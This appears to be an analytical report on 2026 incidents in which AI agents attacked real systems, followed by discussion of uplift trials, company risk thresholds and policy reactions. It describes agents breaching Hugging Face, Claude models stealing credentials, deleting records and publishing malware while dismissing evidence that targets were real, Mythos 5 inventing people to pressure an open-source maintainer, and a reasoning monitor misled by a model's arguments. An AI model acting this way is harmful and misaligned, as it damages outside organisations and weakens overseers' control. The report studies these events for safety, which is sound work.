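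The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days. The agents shared discoveries and continued each other's work, so the attack doesn't show what a criminal with one agent and a small budget could do, though a state or a rich criminal group could afford many agents.

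The agents had narrow reasons for attacking. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from that group. Most agents already had the hidden string they needed but believed that the scoring also required them to have used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the hacking didn't raise their scores. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others.

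OpenAI later tested how often a model would compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI's post doesn't give the starting rate, so the remaining risk is unknown, and even a low rate could matter for a company that runs millions of agents.

Outsiders have checked part of OpenAI's account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their review covered events from 26 June to 13 July, although Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts the start at 7 July. Either period leaves out the warning signs in May and most of the attack on OpenAI's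 own cluster, so the review is better evidence of what the agents did than of why OpenAI took so long to notice.

### Anthropic's four test incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. The incidents involved seven test runs with four models. In every run, the instructions wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access.

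- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, taking login details, downloading users' data and deleting records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it before the repository removed it about an hour later. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to get into a security company's database.
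- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic described three incidents in which it says Claude used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and did not exploit complex flaws. These incidents therefore show that models can break into poorly protected systems, but not that they can beat good defences. When Anthropic described the incidents, it had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

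In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had said it believed the targets were simulated. In September, it concluded instead that the models had been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence left no doubt.

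The reruns also show that a single incident is weak evidence of a model's usual behaviour. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the research model had decided to stop. But when researchers reran that incident from various points, the model continued the attack most of the time, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

To compare more models, Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The incidents alone couldn't provide these rates, but Anthropic is cautious about applying them to real systems because the newer models took these actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

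An ordinary user would probably not have got the same results. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But one of its new monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had argued that the targets were simulated, and this misled the monitoring system.

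McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, argues that such incidents mainly show failures of containment, not a new kind of attacker. Better isolation would have prevented Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's. But the models would be just as skilled if someone deliberately pointed them at a target.

### The UK institute's incident

AISI had a similar problem in the same month, but it had allowed internet access on purpose and switched off the developers' hacking filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

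Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) went outside the exercise. The difference is less informative than it looks, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. Separately, a member of the public who suspected a file was malicious opened it in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though some of the actions had limited effects. It says the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow.

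These failures are informative because cyber ranges rarely include a suspicious human. Mythos 5 can finish long simulated attacks but did not persuade this maintainer. One refusal doesn't show how other maintainers would react, and a patient attacker could approach hundreds of them.

The agents' actions began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no real-time monitoring of the exercise itself.

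Some of the instructions contained a mistake that made the exercise look impossible to solve within its rules, which may have led the agents to other targets. But in some runs, an agent went outside the exercise even though it had everything it needed. AISI says it hadn't specifically told the agents to avoid using the internet in this way. OpenAI, however, says the instructions did forbid what its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did, according to Shepparton News. If so, the lack of a rule can't explain that model's actions.

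### Missing denominators

These incidents prove that AI agents can break into some live systems that nobody set up for them to attack. We can't tell from the incidents how often such attacks succeed, because that requires a count of attempts as well as successes, and the available counts are poor substitutes for that.

| Count | Out of | Apparent rate | Why it isn't a success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
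| "A handful" of intrusions in the 2025 campaign | About 30 targets | 10% to 20%, if a handful means three to six | People chose the targets and approved each stage |
| 7 test runs in which Claude broke into real systems | 481 million records that Anthropic searched | 1 in 69 million | Very few of the records involved a chance to attack a real system |
| 10 AISI runs with actions against real targets | 122 runs | 8% | It counts attempts, and the serious ones failed |
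| 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse in a year | Unknown | Unknown | Nobody knows how many accounts went unnoticed |

Even a complete list of known attacks could give the wrong success rate, because investigators may be more likely to hear about some outcomes than others. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed, a rate of 5%. If investigators learn of 80% of the successes, because victims notice the damage, but only 10% of the failures, they will see 40 successes and 95 failures and estimate a rate of about 30%. If successful attackers instead hide well, investigators might learn of 20% of the successes and 40% of the failures. They would see 10 successes and 380 failures and estimate a rate of under 3%.

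Some cases probably remain hidden. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 test runs missed the January incident because it didn't include the relevant records, so the incident went unnoticed for about seven months. The company then widened its search to 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Few other developers have published a search on that scale. Philip Torr, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, suggests in Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that some companies may have been less forthcoming than OpenAI and Hugging Face.

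Misuse is even harder to count. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, and some attackers split their work among several companies' models. No AI company can see what attackers do with an open model on their own computers. Capable open models are available without the safeguards that commercial models have. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to analyse the July attack after those safeguards blocked its investigators.

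Rising counts of AI-enabled attacks are ambiguous. CSIS cites the security company CrowdStrike, which recorded 89% more attacks by AI-enabled adversaries in 2025 than in 2024. Most of them used existing methods. The rise could mean that AI is making more attacks possible, that existing attackers have started using AI, or that investigators have become better at recognising its use.

METR has collected 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let outside researchers investigate the worst ones. Estimating how often agents attack real systems would also require companies to publish how many runs gave an agent the opportunity to do so.

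### Whether AI has enabled a biological attack

No public case appears to show AI enabling a biological attack. The closest evidence is Anthropic's September 2026 report of five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries.

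Claude's help varied in importance. In one case, a researcher used Claude over several weeks to plan bird flu experiments, but safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models limited the work to its weakest ones. Anthropic judged Claude's contribution mainly clerical. In another case, Claude took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. An application is only an early step toward a laboratory result, and Anthropic didn't compare any of these researchers with similar ones who lacked AI.

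The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* says researchers in these cases used AI "to develop biological weapons". This treats help with individual research tasks as work on an actual weapon. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence that biological threats with Claude's help are imminent. It draws the more limited conclusion that state-linked researchers want access to American models and evade the company's controls to get it.

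Other coverage is more careful. Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) treats such an attack as a possible threat, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says that the most serious warnings rest on limited evidence.

The lack of a known attack is only slightly reassuring, because such attacks are rare anyway. Suppose one would happen every ten years on average without AI, and AI has doubled that rate. The chance of seeing no attack in two years would still be 67%, compared with 82% if AI had made no difference. A secret weapons programme might also leave no public trace for much longer than two years.

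## Forecasts, risk thresholds and company safety reports

AI does not appear to have enabled a biological attack, and nobody knows how often AI-assisted hacking succeeds. Companies therefore have to judge how dangerous a model is mainly from tests. To estimate the probability of harm from a test result, they have to make assumptions about who would use the model, how often those people would try to cause harm, and what else might stop them.

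### Predictions about the Active Site trial

Before the Active Site trial had produced results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares their predictions with the results.

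| Share of novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction of the whole group | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The whole group's prediction for novices with AI was about five times too high. Chance can't explain this, because four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of at most about 13%, below even the superforecasters' prediction of 16%. The prediction of 12% for novices without AI was closer, and the result of five successes among 76 people is compatible with it.

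Virologists know the work best, but their predictions of the success rates were the furthest off. Their median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.3, which is closer to the actual result than the doubling implied by the superforecasters' medians. In percentage points, the superforecasters were slightly closer, predicting a gain of 8 points while the virologists predicted 10. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant.

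The forecasters also estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage in 2028. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and 9 raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%.

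Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters to imagine that a repeat of the trial in 2026 found a fivefold uplift, with 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without it. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If the risk stayed at that level, the extra 0.4 percentage points would mean one more outbreak every 250 years.

Deliberate misuse could rise by much more than the total does. If half of the 0.3% comes from laboratory accidents and other causes unrelated to novices' skill, the other half would have to rise from 0.15% to 0.55%, almost fourfold, to bring the total to 0.7%.

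The estimate also doesn't isolate the effect of uplift. A forecaster who learned of a fivefold uplift might conclude that AI was improving quickly in other ways too, and raise the estimate for that reason. Such outbreaks are too rare to check the estimate against outcomes. The forecasters did poorly on the trial, where their answers could be checked, which is a reason not to rely heavily on their estimate. Their estimates were closer together in the second survey, but they had seen each other's answers by then, so some may have moved towards the group.

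The forecasters considered a fivefold uplift unlikely. After seeing the results, they expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if the study were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Those figures may be too low, because models' test scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

### From a test score to a yearly cost

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a formula to turn hacking ability into money. For each type of attack,

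expected yearly harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the total with AI minus the total without it.

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $1 million. The yearly harm is $200 million. If AI raises attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 3%, the harm rises to $360 million, so AI has added $160 million. Anterola and colleagues then multiply the added harm by a factor for how widely the company releases the model.

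Releasing a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview to the public through an ordinary paid interface would add an estimated $67.9 billion of harm a year, though most of the inputs to that estimate are guesses.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Cybercrime without AI costs $500 billion a year | An estimate from surveys and security spending, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
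| The model completes a whole network attack 60% of the time | AISI's simulated company network, which had no defenders |
| How the $500 billion divides among types of attack | A guess, adjusted so that the parts add up to the total |
| How many more attacks AI causes | A guess |
| How much restricting access reduces harm | A guess |

The measured input has little effect on the total. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, email fraud and common malicious software. AISI's simulation starts with the attacker already inside the network and tests none of these. The formula also assumes that AI doesn't help defenders. If AI helped them enough to cancel three-quarters of the added low-skill crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

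Anterola and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and make only one strong claim, that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. The claim has a wide margin, since the formula gives about $13.6 billion even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year. But both calculations use the same guesses about what AI adds, so the margin is not evidence that those guesses are right.

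They also propose a trigger that doesn't depend on money. A company would strengthen its safeguards once a model's success rate on AISI's 32-step simulation was clearly above zero. To keep one lucky run from triggering this, the company would calculate a confidence interval with the standard Clopper–Pearson method and act only if the lower end was above zero. However, the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds at least once, so a single lucky run could still trigger the rule. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. Requiring a lower end of at least 5% would solve the problem, because a model would then need three successes in ten attempts.

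Anterola and colleagues give no figure for biology, because nobody has observed N, P or h for a modern biological attack. Estimates for hacking can improve as data on real attacks arrive, but estimates for biology would rest on expert opinion indefinitely. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage, as in a ten-step hacking chain, can also make an attack look harder than it is if the calculation includes only one of several ways to get through a stage. If someone has two independent ways, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%.

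### Company thresholds and the tests behind them

Most companies set capability thresholds instead of estimating harm directly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the usual reasoning. The company works out how a model could cause severe harm, sets measurable capability levels, and withholds very capable models until it has adequate safeguards. Most thresholds describe uplift or attacks on real systems, but many of the tests measure single tasks.

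The wording below comes from the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and from the OpenAI and Google DeepMind thresholds that Anterola and colleagues collected. DeepMind's wording dates from September 2025. OpenAI's threshold for AI research appears in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Meta's scenarios come from the earlier framework that Meta applied to Code World Model.

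| | What the threshold describes | Kind of result it describes | What the company mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | | | |
| Anthropic | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could be catastrophic | Uplift, through to real-world completion | Single tasks, and uplift in written plans |
| OpenAI (High) | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Uplift | Single tasks, and probing by experts |
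| Google DeepMind | Give people with low to medium resources uplift that adds "expected harm at severe scale" | Uplift and harm | Early-warning tests, and expert judgement |
| Meta | Spread moderately destructive weapons to less skilled people, or highly destructive ones to experts | Uplift | Single tasks |
| **Hacking** | | | |
| Anthropic | No threshold | None | Single tasks and full chains |
| OpenAI (High) | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and use of important flaws | Real-world completion | Single tasks and full chains |
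| Google DeepMind | Give uplift in high-impact attacks that adds severe harm | Uplift and harm | Early-warning tests, and expert judgement |
| Meta | Take over a well-protected company network, or exploit critical flaws in popular software before anyone can fix them | Real-world completion | Single tasks |
| **AI research** | | | |
| Anthropic | Replace all its researchers and engineers, or double the pace of AI progress | A change in real research | Models' progress, staff surveys and tests |
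| OpenAI (High) | Give every researcher the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Uplift | The framework doesn't specify the tests |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially accelerate AI progress | A change in real research | Tests, and the company's own progress |
| Meta | No threshold | None | None |

The mismatch is especially clear in Meta's hacking tests. Meta's threshold involves a company network with up-to-date software and strong login checks, but Meta tested Code World Model only on puzzles, practice machines and exercises in exploiting flaws. Meta acknowledges that these tests leave out realistic networks and defenders. The gap mattered little for Code World Model, which failed most of the puzzles. But if a model passed every test, Meta would still have no evidence on whether that model had reached the threshold.

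Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the earlier framework, requires safeguards if a model would "substantially contribute" to one of the company's threat scenarios. Meta has no fixed set of tests for judging this, and either of two executives can approve a release.

Anthropic has had the opposite problem with its higher biology threshold, which was too easy to meet. Anterola and colleagues report that it used to cover any model that could "significantly help" capable groups make weapons far worse than past catastrophes. Anthropic conceded in April 2026 that, read literally, "many models already" provided such help. The July policy requires that a model "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic may be right that the old wording was too broad, but it raised the threshold after models had met the literal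 wording, so outsiders have reason to doubt that the new wording will constrain the company any more than the old one did.

Anthropic also says it cannot specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Some flexibility makes sense because tests go out of date quickly, but without an agreed test, nobody can later show that the company ignored a result. The first version of the policy was stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in that version, Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

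A numerical threshold can also be hard to apply. In trials where experts wrote plans, Anthropic treated a doubling of scores as a warning sign. Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, according to Anterola and colleagues. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so either model's true effect could have been more than a doubling.

In AI research, a company can come much closer to measuring what its threshold describes, because it can observe its own work. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives a good reason to use this evidence: outsiders are unlikely to put more effort into DeepMind's kind of research than DeepMind does. By contrast, someone misusing a model might put more effort into drawing out its abilities than DeepMind did in testing.

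Anthropic's threshold requires two years' worth of AI progress in one year. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year. AI must also plausibly have caused much of the acceleration. METR's October estimate of the company's acceleration is right at this threshold, and its range includes values on both sides. Whether the company has reached the threshold also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with one fixed earlier period, while Anthropic's rule uses the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much.

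*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared 12 companies' policies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, partly because words such as "severe" have no measurable meaning. The scores describe written commitments, so a company with a vague policy may still act carefully. They also predate the latest versions of the policies, but Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* makes a similar criticism of DeepMind's April 2026 update. It considers the update an improvement, but one that still relies on the company's own judgement.

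### Safety reports side by side

Companies apply these thresholds in their system cards and similar safety reports.

| Model | Main evidence | Company's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Early-warning tests | Below DeepMind's biology threshold |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Experts' written plans, and a biological design test on which it beat about 75% of human participants. AISI separately tested its hacking | Treated as past the lower biology threshold as a precaution, but below the higher one. No hacking threshold |
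| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and 2 completions in 10 attempts at AISI's 32-step simulation | High for biology and hacking |
| GPT-6 Astra (August 2026, before release) | Preliminary hacking tests and expert judgement | OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical for hacking |
| Beam (November 2026) | Biology questions, computer tasks and a trial with 20 novices, plus hacking tests | "Limited" in every area |

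The companies' judgements aren't comparable, because each measures danger against a different baseline. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Reflection AI compares Beam with other models that anyone can download, and by "Limited" it means that Beam adds little to the danger they already pose. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that the model stays at the same risk levels as Muse Spark, which it extends. OpenAI could therefore rate a model High because it greatly helps novices, while Reflection AI could rate the same model "Limited".

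Beam may be such a model. It scored 52% on the virology test's text-only questions, close to GPT-5.5's score on a different set of questions. On SecureBio's test about dangerous human pathogens, it scored 61%, the highest of the 13 open models that Reflection compared, though the next four were within about a point. The reference score for experts is 31%.

Reflection's reasoning is sound for a single release. If people can already download an equally capable model, withholding Beam would prevent little harm. Over many releases, though, the baseline keeps rising. If each of ten models raises the danger by 5%, every company can call its own contribution small, but the total danger rises by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). DeepMind also considers what other companies' models can do when it decides whether a risk is acceptable.

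Anterola and colleagues present GPT-5.5 as an example of a threshold that worked. OpenAI judged that the model had reached its High threshold and added safeguards, whereas Mythos Preview was better at hacking but triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic nevertheless gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, a tighter restriction than OpenAI's. The lack of a threshold didn't weaken protection in this case, but without one, nobody outside Anthropic could have predicted what the company would do.

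### Reflection's trial with 20 novices

Reflection asked 20 people without scientific training to plan how to reconstruct a historical pandemic virus in a laboratory. Ten used an early version of Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, another open model. They had five hours, and an expert graded their plans on 14 points. Reflection states that nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4. But nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user scored 56. If that person had been randomly assigned to the Beam group and scored the same, Beam would have averaged about 6 and Kimi K3 about 1. Reflection acknowledges this outlier but still describes the result as evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam.

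Reflection also concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't show this, because it had no group working without AI. It is somewhat reassuring that most people made no progress even with a model's help. But one nonzero score among ten Beam users is compatible with a true rate of nonzero scores as high as 45%, and AI may have helped the person who scored 56 a great deal. The conclusion is a merged claim, because it presents the quality of a few written plans as a measurement of uplift.

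In the Amazon study *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with minimal training to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some planned with AI, some planned without it, and others planned without it and then used it to revise their work. Comparing these groups separates AI's help in writing a plan from its help in improving one. The experts who graded the plans didn't know who had used AI.

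In all four areas, some AI-assisted plans received expert-level ratings for the quality of their instructions. From those ratings alone, Gupta and colleagues might have called the model dangerous in every area. But when they compared people who had AI with people who lacked it, they confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks. They had set their criteria in advance, so they couldn't choose a convenient definition of "material" after seeing the results. However, the study measured only plans, and nobody can check the graders' estimates of how likely each plan was to succeed.

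### The "cannot rule it out" argument

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which was then unreleased. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company tightened its security, paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, and began monitoring the model's reasoning wherever it acted as an agent. OpenAI had no proof that Astra could break into well-protected real systems. It had reasoned the same way in 2025, when it treated GPT-5 as High for biology while saying it did "not have definitive evidence". Anthropic had applied its stronger biology safeguards to Claude Opus 4 on similar grounds.

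The case for acting this early rests on the difference between the two possible mistakes. An unnecessary safeguard costs money and delay, and the company can remove it later. A missing safeguard could lead to harm that nobody can undo. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, L the harm it would cause, r the share of that harm that safeguards would prevent, and C their cost. Safeguards are worthwhile if

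p × r × L > C

If the harm would cost 200 times as much as the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent half of it, they are worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 1%. At 5%, their expected benefit is five times their cost. A company that waited until danger was more likely than not would therefore act far too late.

Proof that a model is dangerous also tends to come late, since several new models may come out before a wet-lab trial is finished. The clearest proof would be a successful attack. Testing for dangerous capabilities can itself be dangerous, as OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face intrusion, so a developer needs strong security before it runs the tests that might show the security was necessary. A company that plans to let anyone download the model has to judge the risk before release.

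The objection is that "we cannot rule it out" makes weak evidence sound like a finding. The phrase is true of both a 2% chance and a 90% chance, but a reader who sees it next to the word "Critical" will probably assume something closer to 90%. It can also reflect the limits of the tests more than the model's abilities, because once the tests are saturated, a company can't rule out danger for any strong model, including harmless ones.

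Safeguards have drawbacks for the public as well. In July, for example, they blocked Hugging Face's investigators. A company may also gain from a reputation for building powerful models, which is a reason to be sceptical when it says a model is dangerous without publishing its evidence.

These are good reasons for companies to change how they describe their decisions, but not to wait for proof before acting. A company can act on a 5% chance of danger and state that probability. It can name the tests the model passed, the result that would have ruled out danger, and the evidence that would lead it to relax the safeguards. OpenAI did some of this in August, when it quoted the threshold and called its results preliminary. But it gave no scores or probability, so outsiders couldn't tell how worried it was.

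GPT-6 Astra's later success on AISI's Zero Energy network made the precaution look reasonable. The evidence for Critical ability is much stronger than it was in August, but it still comes from simulations. Part of the threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems".

### Reporting standards

Several groups want companies to publish enough detail for outsiders to make such judgements. STREAM sets criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. Gupta and colleagues report that when STREAM's creators checked companies' safety reports, none met all the criteria. The missing details make it hard to compare models from different companies.

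Some companies now promise to report more about their tests. Meta's framework commits it to describing its methods, how hard it tried to draw out a model's abilities, and the results of comparable models and, where available, human experts. It also says it will disclose known problems that could make its tests a poor guide to real-world risk. For hacking tests, Anterola and colleagues would require companies to fix the number of attempts, the software around the model and the amount of text it can process before testing starts. Without those rules, a company could run a test several ways and report the result it preferred.

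Full disclosure doesn't guarantee a sound conclusion. Reflection's report explains the limits of each biology test, often in more detail than larger companies provide, and mentions the novice trial's small sample, outlier and lack of laboratory work. Those details show that the report's conclusion about uplift goes too far. A standard could prevent such errors by requiring a company to name the kind of result behind each conclusion. Reflection would then have had to write that its claim about uplift rested on written plans, with no comparison group.

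Public reports may leave out some of the most important evidence. A detailed account of a biological test could help an attacker, and companies also remove information to protect trade secrets. Outside reviewers who see the full evidence can partly make up for this. Anthropic's policy now provides for such reviews of its risk reports, though Anthropic chooses the reviewers.

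## How merged claims have misled policy debate

Most people, including many officials, learn about AI tests from news stories, speeches and summaries, which can easily leave out the test conditions. The resulting claims can make AI look more or less dangerous than the evidence shows. They do the most damage when a government or company acts on them, though few of the official decisions in the cases below seem to have depended on an exaggeration.

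### The reaction to Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to a meeting about it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television (Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, 2026). A week later, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said Anthropic might have discovered how to "crack the whole cyber risk world open" (Reuters, *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model*, 2026). By 17 April, The Irish Times had run the headline *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026).

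The evidence was much narrower. Anthropic had said the model found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. After the announcement, AISI published its results from the puzzles and the simulated company network. Neither set of results involved a bank. To threaten the banking system, an attacker would need such a model, a way past a bank's defences, and the ability to do damage that the bank couldn't quickly repair. Still, most of the officials spoke only of what might happen, and it was reasonable to tell banks to check their defences.

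In an April video, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, called Mythos an AI that could "break into almost any computer on Earth". He withdrew the line in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* and explained his reasoning. Mythos seemed to find serious unknown flaws in all the main browsers and operating systems, much as the best state hacking groups can. Those groups can get into any ordinary device with enough effort, so he reasoned that Mythos probably could too, given time and some human help. He now thinks this went too far, because a model may find flaws in a system without being able to combine enough of them to get in. His original line was a merged claim because it treated success at finding flaws as success at breaking into almost any real target.

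Some official action followed directly from the announcement. Banks began testing the model after the US government urged them to take it seriously, according to Insurance Journal (2026). City AM's *Andrew Bailey steers push for Anthropic to meet global watchdog over Mythos* reports that Anthropic was to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. Bailey, who chairs the board, later told the G20 countries that AI's effect on cyber risk was the "most immediate concern" for the financial system, according to Gizmodo.

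The most important decision was an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. Cybersecurity Dive calls it a striking change of direction for an administration that had scrapped an earlier rule on sharing safety tests, and attributes the change to Mythos. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), doesn't name any model. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

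In May, Trump had refused to sign a version that allowed up to 90 days. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that the adviser David Sacks secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory.

The order's threshold depends only on what a model can do in tests, not on evidence that it makes attackers more successful or can beat a defended network. Test results alone would be a poor basis for banning a model, but the order mainly strengthens government defences and gives some defenders early access. AISI's finding that Mythos Preview could take over a weakly defended network was enough to justify those measures without the exaggerated claims.

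### The best arguments for alarm and for scepticism

The argument for alarm doesn't depend on Mythos Preview being a huge leap because, as Wiblin points out, the right response depends on how much AI can do and how fast it is improving, whichever model is ahead. Security fixes in Firefox rose from 25 in January to 423 in April, and he estimates that Mythos and the software Mozilla had built around earlier models both contributed a lot. If GPT-5.5 is just as capable, that is more worrying, because it would mean the ability is spreading faster.

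*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, treats AISI's results as a minimum because attackers can pay for more computing and build better tools around a model. It also argues that defenders repair flaws too slowly. In one survey of organisations that run industrial equipment, only 15% installed security updates at least once a month.

IAPS's most dramatic figure is the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its confirmed use by attackers, which fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. Part of this fall may not be real, because if the averages group flaws by disclosure date, the April 2026 figure could include only flaws that were exploited almost immediately. Suppose attackers exploit half of all flaws after one day and the other half after two years. The true average is about a year, but a count made one week after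 disclosure would give an average of one day.

The sceptics' best argument is that attackers often don't need to find unknown flaws. CSIS reports that 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 used no malicious software, and that many attackers got in with stolen or leaked passwords. An attacker who already has a password gains little from a model that finds such flaws. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, passes on another objection from a friend in cybersecurity, that outsiders couldn't test the model and didn't know how much people had helped it.

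Some sceptics also argued that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and that its release caused no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence, since safeguards may have worked, criminals may have been slow to change their methods, or victims may not have noticed yet.

The sceptics were right that nothing published in April showed that Mythos could break into a bank. But much of their case was about how big an advance the model was, which makes little difference to whether organisations should repair their systems faster, as CSIS and IAPS both wanted. Marcus suspected hype but still called for government oversight of releases, because outsiders can't tell a real warning from marketing.

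### Rewriting a headline

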